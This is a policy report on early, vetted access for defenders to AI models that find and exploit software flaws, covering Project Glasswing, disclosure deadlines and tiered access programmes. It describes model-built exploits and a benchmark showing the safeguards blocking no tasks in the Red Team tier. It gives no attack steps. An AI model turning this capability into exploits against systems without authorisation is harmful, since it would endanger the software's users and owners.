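# Giving Defenders First Access to AI That Finds Software Vulnerabilities

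## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

Some AI models can now search the code of an operating system or a web browser and find security flaws that people have missed for decades. These models are as useful to attackers as to defenders, so some developers have let chosen defenders use theirs first. In the best-known arrangement, Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic began offering its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of firms and open-source programmers in April 2026. The reasoning is that existing software holds a limited stock of flaws (all those in the code at a given time, known or unknown), and that defenders who start early can repair many of them before attackers have equally good tools. To judge that reasoning, one has to know what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last user installs the repair.

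### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the change that removes it. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which an earlier model, Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

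A flaw that becomes public usually gets a CVE number, a standard identifier such as CVE-2026-5194. Each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same thing (CVE Program, *Terminology*). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on figures from Google's threat analysts. The year's CVEs had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). These counts miss some flaws because programmers sometimes ship a fix without publicly saying what it fixes.

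A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before anyone has publicly disclosed it. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known, usually with a patch available, but still present on many machines because their owners have not installed the patch. (Researchers also use "zero-day" more loosely, for any flaw nobody knew about before, whether or not anyone has attacked through it. Carlini and colleagues do.)

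More than twenty years ago, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* divided the life of a vulnerability into introduction, discovery, private exploitation by the finder and a small group, disclosure, public exploitation and the release of a fix. These events can happen in a different order, and some may never happen. The private report to the software's maintainer and the installation of the fix also matter here. Rescorla drew installation as a slow decline in the number of vulnerable machines.

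The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview had found by April 2026 was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 the project added a feature called selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiving computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived, so the sender can resend only the missing ones. The new code did not fully check the values it received, so a malformed message could crash the machine. Nobody noticed for 27 years. In 2019 Check Point Research reported a different flaw in the same feature, and OpenBSD's developers fixed that one but missed the older one.

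Anthropic's researchers found the 1998 flaw with Mythos Preview in early 2026. The patch file from OpenBSD (2026) dates the three-line repair to 19 March. The developer bluhm (2026), in *OpenBSD Errata*, announced the fix the next day, for users to install with the system's update tool. Anthropic published its account on 7 April. Plura (2026), in *OpenBSD 7.9*, pointed out that OpenBSD had labelled the repair a reliability fix, and thought it likely that no one had ever used the flaw in practice. The case is better evidence of how long a mistake can survive expert attention than of how much damage it can do.

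Here the defenders got there first, which Rescorla called white hat discovery. In the opposite case, black hat discovery, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it quietly until somebody notices. Let *C*pub be the damage done by intrusions after the flaw becomes public, and *C*priv the damage done while only the attacker and a few associates know of it. Then:

- cost if a defender finds it first = *C*pub
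- cost if an attacker finds it first = *C*priv + *C*pub
- gain from the defender's being first = *C*priv

Rescorla thought this probably overstates the gain, since administrators patch faster when they know attacks are under way. *C*pub appears on both lines because even a flaw that a defender finds and reports properly has a dangerous period after disclosure, when all attackers learn of it and many machines still lack the fix.

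### The disclosure clock

Coordinated disclosure is the software community's custom for keeping *C*pub down. The finder tells the maintainer privately, keeps quiet for an agreed time, and then publishes. The silence gives the maintainer time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages delay. Google (2010) proposed a 60-day deadline for critical flaws, and the company moved to 90 days in February 2015. Project Zero, Google's team of professional vulnerability researchers, adopted deadlines out of concern that patches were taking too long. The deadlines seem to have worked. Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the issues the team had raised since its founding.

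By 2026, maintainers usually had 90 days from the report to produce a patch, and the finder then waited some weeks before publishing details so that users could install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme, put this second wait at about 45 days, while Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and the security firm Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* set it at 30. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77; with a 45-day wait, they would have come out on day 92. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the finder published the details then, unless the vendor could promise a patch within another 14 days. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

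Disclosure rules are less strict than they appear. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that Anthropic had promised in its policy both to share details as soon as a patch was out and to withhold full technical details for 45 days. These promises are consistent only if the earlier announcement is little more than a notice that the flaw exists. Deadlines also slip. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still undisclosed, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

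That acknowledgement came with new deadlines. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest. It also shortens the wait after a patch to 30 days. Three days earlier, Silvanovich had announced a stricter policy for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report regardless of when the patch appears, and will cut that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

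The reasons behind the deadlines matter more to the argument over early access than the number of days. The 90-day convention assumed that fixes are made at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw independently (rediscovery). Anthropic now rejects both assumptions and says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate. Silvanovich agrees about rediscovery and adds that attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after the patch protects nobody and gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic evidently still thinks withholding them has some benefit. The schedule for shortening deadlines is gradual because vendors consulted by Project Zero worried that if deadlines shorten before repair processes improve, finders will expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and some vendors may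 stop trying to meet deadlines they cannot meet.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

Programmers had automatic ways of looking for flaws long before language models. One is fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer such as AFL also records which parts of the code each input runs. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them again, so it works deeper into the program without any understanding of what the program is for. It can run for months, and every crash comes with the input that caused it. Fuzzers are bad at finding flaws that appear only under very specific conditions that random changes almost never produce. FFmpeg, a library that many video services depend on, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old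 flaw in it. Triggering the flaw requires a kind of video frame that ordinary video never contains.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover paths through the program that no test has taken. An analyser might trace whether a number received from the network can be used as a position in memory without first being checked. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will misbehave, so an analyser has to approximate. Its designers must balance missed flaws against false alarms about sound code. People have to review the alarms, and they soon stop reading them if too many are false.

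### How Claude Mythos Preview searched code

A language model working as an agent, meaning it can run programs and act on the results, combines parts of both methods. It reads the code, as an analyser does, and runs the program to see what happens. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work; Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general gains in coding and reasoning. They placed the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code for likely mistakes, ran the program to test each idea, added debugging output where it helped, and finished with either a report or a statement that it had found nothing.

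The researchers ran many copies of this agent in parallel and gave each a different file to concentrate on, because hundreds of agents might otherwise have found the same flaw. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet would score 5. The agents started with the highest-scoring files and worked down.

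The researchers confirmed flaws using AddressSanitizer, a crash detector that adds checks to a program when it is built. If the program then accesses memory it should not, the detector stops it and produces a report. A claimed flaw that triggers the detector is a real error rather than a false report from the model. The same team had earlier sent 112 reports from Opus 4.6 to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and all of them proved correct. Because the researchers relied on this detector, the early results are weighted heavily towards memory errors, which are common in older languages such as C and C++. The detector does not report a flaw that lets the wrong person log in, because that flaw does not make the program crash.

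Another copy of the model then assessed whether each of the detector's reports was real and worth attention. Outside security firms reproduce a share of the findings and judge how severe each one is before it goes to the maintainers. This human review is the slow step. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that the maintainers will probably never fix. By the same date, maintainers had received 5,087 reports. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these directly, without the firms' check, and some of them may be false alarms.

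The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, that figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The whole search is the fairer measure of cost, and its price is still small for a company, a criminal group or an intelligence service.

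### What a head start consists of

Even if attackers could afford to run the same search, restricting access to the model might delay them. The access window is the period in which selected defenders can use a capability that attackers cannot yet use. Its length, called the lead time, is measured from the defenders' first use to the day attackers have a comparable tool. Nobody granting early access knows the lead time in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

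Finding a flaw during the window protects no one until a fix is installed. Remediation is the work of checking the finding, writing the fix, releasing it and getting it installed. Meanwhile, programmers keep writing new code, which brings an inflow of new flaws. If remediation finishes within the window, attackers who later get the tool won't find that flaw. If the patch is out but half the machines lack it, the flaw is an n-day, and attackers can study the patch to locate it. In Rescorla's terms, the head start avoids *C*priv wherever an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first, and it may bring *C*pub forward.

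There are already signs of that second effect. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Greig reported that they attributed the rise to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They thought attackers might be finding it easier to have AI models analyse patches and published notices than to look for unknown flaws.

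Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, as they believe fuzzers did, but concede that attackers could gain in the short run if AI companies release the models carelessly. The period in between remains in dispute. Giving defenders early access might change who benefits during that period, or only when the same flaws become public.

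## Who has been given early access, and on what terms

In 2022, before any model could find flaws in OpenBSD, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a way for developers to control who uses their models, which he called structured access. The debate then was mostly about whether companies should publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Shevlane suggested that developers keep the weights and let people use the model over the internet, where the developer can limit what users do, watch for abuse and cut people off. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes use this arrangement, with members sending requests to a model that the developer or its cloud partner runs.

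Structured access mainly aimed to keep tools from people who might misuse them. Differential access, proposed in 2025, also aims to get tools to defenders sooner. The developer chooses one of three approaches, with stricter ones for models with more dangerous abilities. For weak capabilities, the developer promotes access by opening the tool to everyone, and may pay or help particular defenders to adopt it. For capabilities in the middle of the range, the developer manages access by checking who its customers are, giving different users different powers, and favouring defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers. This takes considerable administration and may need new technical controls. For the strongest capabilities, the developer denies access by default, admitting only a few defenders after strict vetting and monitoring them constantly. At the extreme, only the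 developer and governments use the model.

The developer decides which defenders come first by rating how securely they could handle the tool and how much society depends on them. These ratings can conflict, as with a hospital that many people depend on but that may have hardly any security staff. One scheme in the proposal avoids this problem by having the model's owner keep the model and run test attacks for other organisations. In another, a small, trusted group of "keystone" defenders looks for flaws in software that many others use. Project Glasswing began much like the keystone scheme, with a membership small enough to count as denial by default.

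### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the project with twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

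Members could search their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on working systems). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model. The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. Anthropic gave much less in cash, donating $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security bodies, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Members could also use the model to write patches, but the volunteers who maintain free software are short of time, and only the donations could pay for their time.

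Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies as members, for a total of about 120, but the White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials had security concerns. They also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic denied that capacity was a constraint, in a statement included in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Decoder's article also listed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, among the model's users at the time.

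A month later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice the number in the disputed plan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said the company had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks beforehand. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. The company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

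Outsiders can't check the choices against that standard because Anthropic again withheld the names. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources for two of them, the security and data-management firms Netskope and Rubrik. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the project's 200 members.

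### From a secret model to relaxed safeguards

A company can admit far more people if it does not have to give them all the same powers. On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The restricted version, Mythos 5, had some of the safeguards removed. From then on, members had the same model as the public but were permitted to do more with it. In this report, "vetted access" means that the developer checks users, then gives them either a model that others cannot have or a version with fewer restrictions.

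In August Anthropic began offering defenders some of the benefit of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot ask for an exploit. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of findings with suggested repairs. A person has to approve each patch. Security companies began building the model into their own products on the same principle. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

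The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos-class models, meaning models about as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview. The terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood at the start of December, were these:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
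|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
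| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In April, only about 50 chosen organisations had access. By October, a single researcher with a paid account could apply for Defense Access and hope for an answer within two days. The price also fell. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40.

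Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show professional standing, such as an accreditation or a recent CVE credit. A smaller firm without either can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

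Applicants must also protect their own accounts, because anyone who broke into one would have the member's access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic asks for phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. It relies largely on the applicant's own statement that these controls are in place.

Approved users may examine their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. They may also hunt for flaws independently and report them through coordinated disclosure. They need separate approval for each service they provide to clients, and clients may never prompt the model. Anthropic bans certain activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

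To watch for misuse, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default its staff review what its automatic systems flag. But organisations that already hold an exemption from data retention may use the programme internally without Anthropic storing their exchanges. This leaves a notable gap in the monitoring, though Anthropic decides who gets the exemption.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test that shows how far the safeguards drop in each tier. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access, so that tier opened up very little of this kind of work. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no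 safeguards. Preventing misuse in the Red Team tier therefore depends entirely on vetting, monitoring and the member's own security.

In the reorganisation, Anthropic moved all of Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions. New applicants to that tier have to prove that they are authorised to attack systemically important infrastructure and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. A bank or software vendor applying today would probably be placed in a lower tier than one that joined in April.

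### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI opened its programme to more people from the start. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's launch, it announced an extension of Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

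The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, hold an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that attackers cannot copy remotely. Organisations describe their capabilities and the work they want to do, and OpenAI considers, among other things, how much they could strengthen security in general. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

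Members' access varies by model. Blue users get fewer refusals on older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. Red approval also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. These terms change quickly. In mid-November OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only to Red customers, but by the end of the month Blue users within a Red-approved organisation could have them too.

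OpenAI's members, like Anthropic's, may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. Approval does not by itself exempt anyone from data retention. The two companies differ mainly in how they restrict the lower tier. Anthropic lets its Defense members use the newest models but blocks most attack-like requests. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for Blue members, but mostly on models that are a version or more behind. An attacker who got into the lower tier would therefore have a stronger model at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but it would refuse more requests.

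Google, a member of Glasswing, also develops such tools. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free of charge to selected organisations and professionals for research. By contrast, Google's own staff ran Big Sleep, a flaw-finding agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. This resembles the testing service in the differential access proposal in that defenders need no vetting, because they never use the model themselves.

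### Who chooses, and who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described these programmes as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. On 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced its expansion, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for advanced models. Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before release (earlier drafts had 90), and may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* takes this to mean that the government now also has a part in deciding who gets a model first. The government has no formal veto, though, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points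 out that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore knew that the government could help choose recipients, but not what criteria it would use. The government does have an explicit role in Specialized Access, because Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. American officials would therefore have a say in whether a Japanese or French company could test its own country's power grid at that level.

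Nationality also affects access in other ways. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen countries in the June expansion, citing a Financial Times list reported by TechCrunch. All fourteen are friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia are not on the list. Anthropic had never offered its models for sale in either country, and in September 2025 it closed a gap in that policy by refusing to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve. This excludes a Chinese-owned software maker in Singapore, for example, even if its security is good and European hospitals run its code.

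Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, so an independent researcher who needs to write a working exploit has to join a firm or work without that access. A volunteer maintainer needs a paid account to get Defense Access. Nearly everyone else will never apply and depends on members to find the flaws in the software they use and on maintainers to fix them.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

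In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not want to share the findings even with vetted defenders, so they restricted access and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

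The statement came at the end of a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent experts judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for a faster move to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described how the mixed messages left even security experts unsure of the danger. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the secret discovery was unrelated to the published attack, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that no one has said whether the weaknesses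 merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms outright.

A weakness in an algorithm is a very different problem from a large number of coding errors, because it is present in every program that uses the algorithm, even those written without mistakes. Changing three lines fixed the OpenBSD flaw, which was an error in one program, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced. Two computers must use the same algorithm to communicate, so both ends of a connection have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If a weakness turns out to allow decryption, anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the change could still read them, even after the algorithm is replaced.

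This changes the case for giving defenders a head start. A hundred defenders using the same tool to find coding errors can each repair different flaws, but here there may be only one or two discoveries to make, and adding searchers would mainly increase the number of people who know the secret. Defenders can also install the new standards without learning what is wrong with the old ones, so withholding the method harms them less than withholding the details of a coding error would harm the maintainer who has to fix it.

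Anthropic had handled a less dangerous discovery differently. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on HAWK, an algorithm under consideration as a future standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, they shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and gave advance copies of the research to the US government and industry partners before publishing it. Publication put few people at risk because HAWK was still a candidate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted that July, thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms and could test the new ones before relying on them.

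The December findings concern algorithms already in use, and the government that heard of them first has mixed interests. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign communications, so an unpublished weakness is both useful and dangerous to it. Everyone else has to decide how fast to spend money on new cryptography without knowing how badly they need it. Without that information, people spread rumours during the first week that banks were days or weeks from being exposed, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

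## The case for letting defenders go first

The case for early access is much stronger for ordinary coding errors than for broken cryptography. Supporters reason roughly like this:

1. Existing code holds a finite number of flaws.
2. A strong AI model can find most of the flaws that matter.
3. Defenders can fix what they find.
4. Attackers will soon have similar tools.
5. So each month of lead removes flaws that attackers would have used.

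The claim that flaws are finite is nearly true by definition, because a program that never changes can contain only so many mistakes. Murphy and Stone (2025) make the claim about "any fixed system" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, but add that real systems rarely stay fixed and that even repairs can introduce new flaws. Whether existing flaws are few enough, and new ones appear slowly enough, for defenders to reduce the total by much can be tested empirically.

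The other claims are matters of fact. Running a better model over the same code later can show whether the first model found most of the flaws that matter. Counts of reports, patches and installed updates show whether defenders fix what they find, and the release dates of comparable models show how soon attackers could catch up. The conclusion about each month of lead also assumes, though the list doesn't include this, that attackers would have found the same flaws. Fixing a flaw early protects nobody if attackers would never have found it.

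The case also depends on when attackers get similar tools. Defenders can't do much with a lead of only a few days, and they have no need to hurry if attackers never get the tools.

### Holley's argument from cheap discovery

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, made the boldest version of the case in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* in April 2026. Mozilla had just released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Holley admits that until then, people in his position had quietly considered it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Even those attackers would hesitate to use an exploit casually, because using it can expose it.

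Attackers had the advantage because they needed only one way in, while defenders had to close them all. Fuzzers helped find flaws, but they reached some parts of the code much better than others. Finding the remaining flaws took an expert who could reason through the source code, and such experts are rare. Suppose a program has 200 such flaws and each takes an expert three months to find. An attacker who can use any one of them needs three months of expert work, but the defender needs 50 years of it to find them all.

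Holley argues that the attacker's advantage depends on a gap between what machines and people can find. If a model can find all 200 flaws for a few hundred dollars each, the defender can afford to find them all, and the attacker finds nothing new in three months of searching. The model is equally cheap for the attacker, but cheap searching helps the defender more because the defender has to find every flaw.

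Mozilla's engineers, who have years of experience with the work of top security researchers, found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. Mozilla offers this as evidence that the gap is closing. The engineers' judgement is informed, but it can only cover the kinds of flaw that somebody has already found.

Holley also argues that the number of flaws is limited. Mozilla had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Holley disagrees with commentators who expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people can't understand, which would force defenders to start again with each new model. He argues that software like Firefox is complex "but not arbitrarily complex", because programmers build it in separate parts so that people can reason about whether it is correct. He concludes that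 the defects are finite and that defenders will eventually be able to find them all.

In a footnote, Holley adds the condition that people must still be able to understand the code. As AI writes more software, the code may become too complicated for that, and the difficulty of finding its flaws may then grow at least as fast as the models improve. He therefore calls human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems. A company that uses AI to write code its own staff can't follow may lose the advantage AI gave it in searching its old code.

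Mozilla's engineers were a little more cautious in May, writing in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws but were pleased with the progress. More than 100 people had contributed code to the repairs. The engineers had built their own system around the model to remove duplicate reports, rank the rest and track each fix until it shipped. It was working with publicly available models before they got Mythos Preview. They also planned to have the system check each code change as programmers added it, which would reduce the number of new flaws.

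Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process in which it runs a website, by tampering with the shared templates that give JavaScript objects their behaviour. Mozilla then froze those templates by default instead of fixing each case. According to the logs, Mythos Preview tried this route many times and failed. Defenders can therefore sometimes block a whole group of attacks without finding every flaw that would have allowed them.

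Firefox is good evidence that a defender can fix large numbers of flaws, but Mozilla has a skilled security team and was willing to put other work aside. Many software makers have neither advantage.

### Why attackers could gain first

Holley describes where software security could end up. The case for letting defenders go first depends more on what happens before then. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of an attacker and a defender searching the same software. Let N be the number of flaws in it, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender find. If each side finds a random selection, the average number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is:

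A × (N − D) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender, equally good at finding flaws, independently search a program that has ten. If each finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender missed. If each finds five, the average is 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. Tools that improve equally for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Early access is meant to let defenders find more flaws while attackers can still find only a few, so that defenders avoid some of the worst period.

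This also explains a disagreement with Rescorla, who doubted that defenders gain much by searching, because an attacker would rarely have found the same flaw. In the model, his conclusion holds as long as both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but not once defenders can find most of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. The basic pattern held when they made reasonable changes to these assumptions, and defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. To win decisively in the long run, defenders would have to find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treated a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, but fixing a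 flaw takes time, so the bad period lasts longer than the formula implies.

Carlini and colleagues reach a similar view from their work with Mythos Preview. They are optimistic about the long run because they expect defenders to direct their resources more efficiently and use models to fix flaws before new code ships. They also argue that "there are only so many classes of vulnerabilities". This claim is weaker than Holley's, since programmers can make the same class of mistake thousands of times, but it suggests that a model with thorough knowledge of past flaws will recognise most new ones.

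They worry about the transition because the same tools make attacks easier. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In another test, the model started from a report of a known flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took half a day and cost under $1,000. Such work had usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

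When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The researchers warned that the transition might be rough even with careful releases, and they hoped only that early access would let defenders begin securing the most important systems. By June, Anthropic was more ambitious and hoped to "enable a permanent advantage for defenders". A temporary lead could help by reducing the number of existing flaws, but for the advantage to last, defenders would also have to keep new flaws out after attackers had caught up.

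Defenders also need an early start because they are slower to adopt new tools. Carlini and colleagues found that people take time to learn to use models for this work, and advised those without Mythos Preview to practise on weaker models. Another reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools. Organisations in critical sectors find it hard to adopt tools they can't show to be reliable, while an attacker can try one and move on if it fails. If both groups got the same model on the same day, attackers would probably start using it first.

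### The policy case

The main argument that attackers will soon catch up is that Mythos Preview's abilities came from general improvements, which every other AI laboratory is also pursuing, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, cited an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and inferred that adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. The estimate was for AI ability in general, so the gap in finding flaws could have been longer or shorter.

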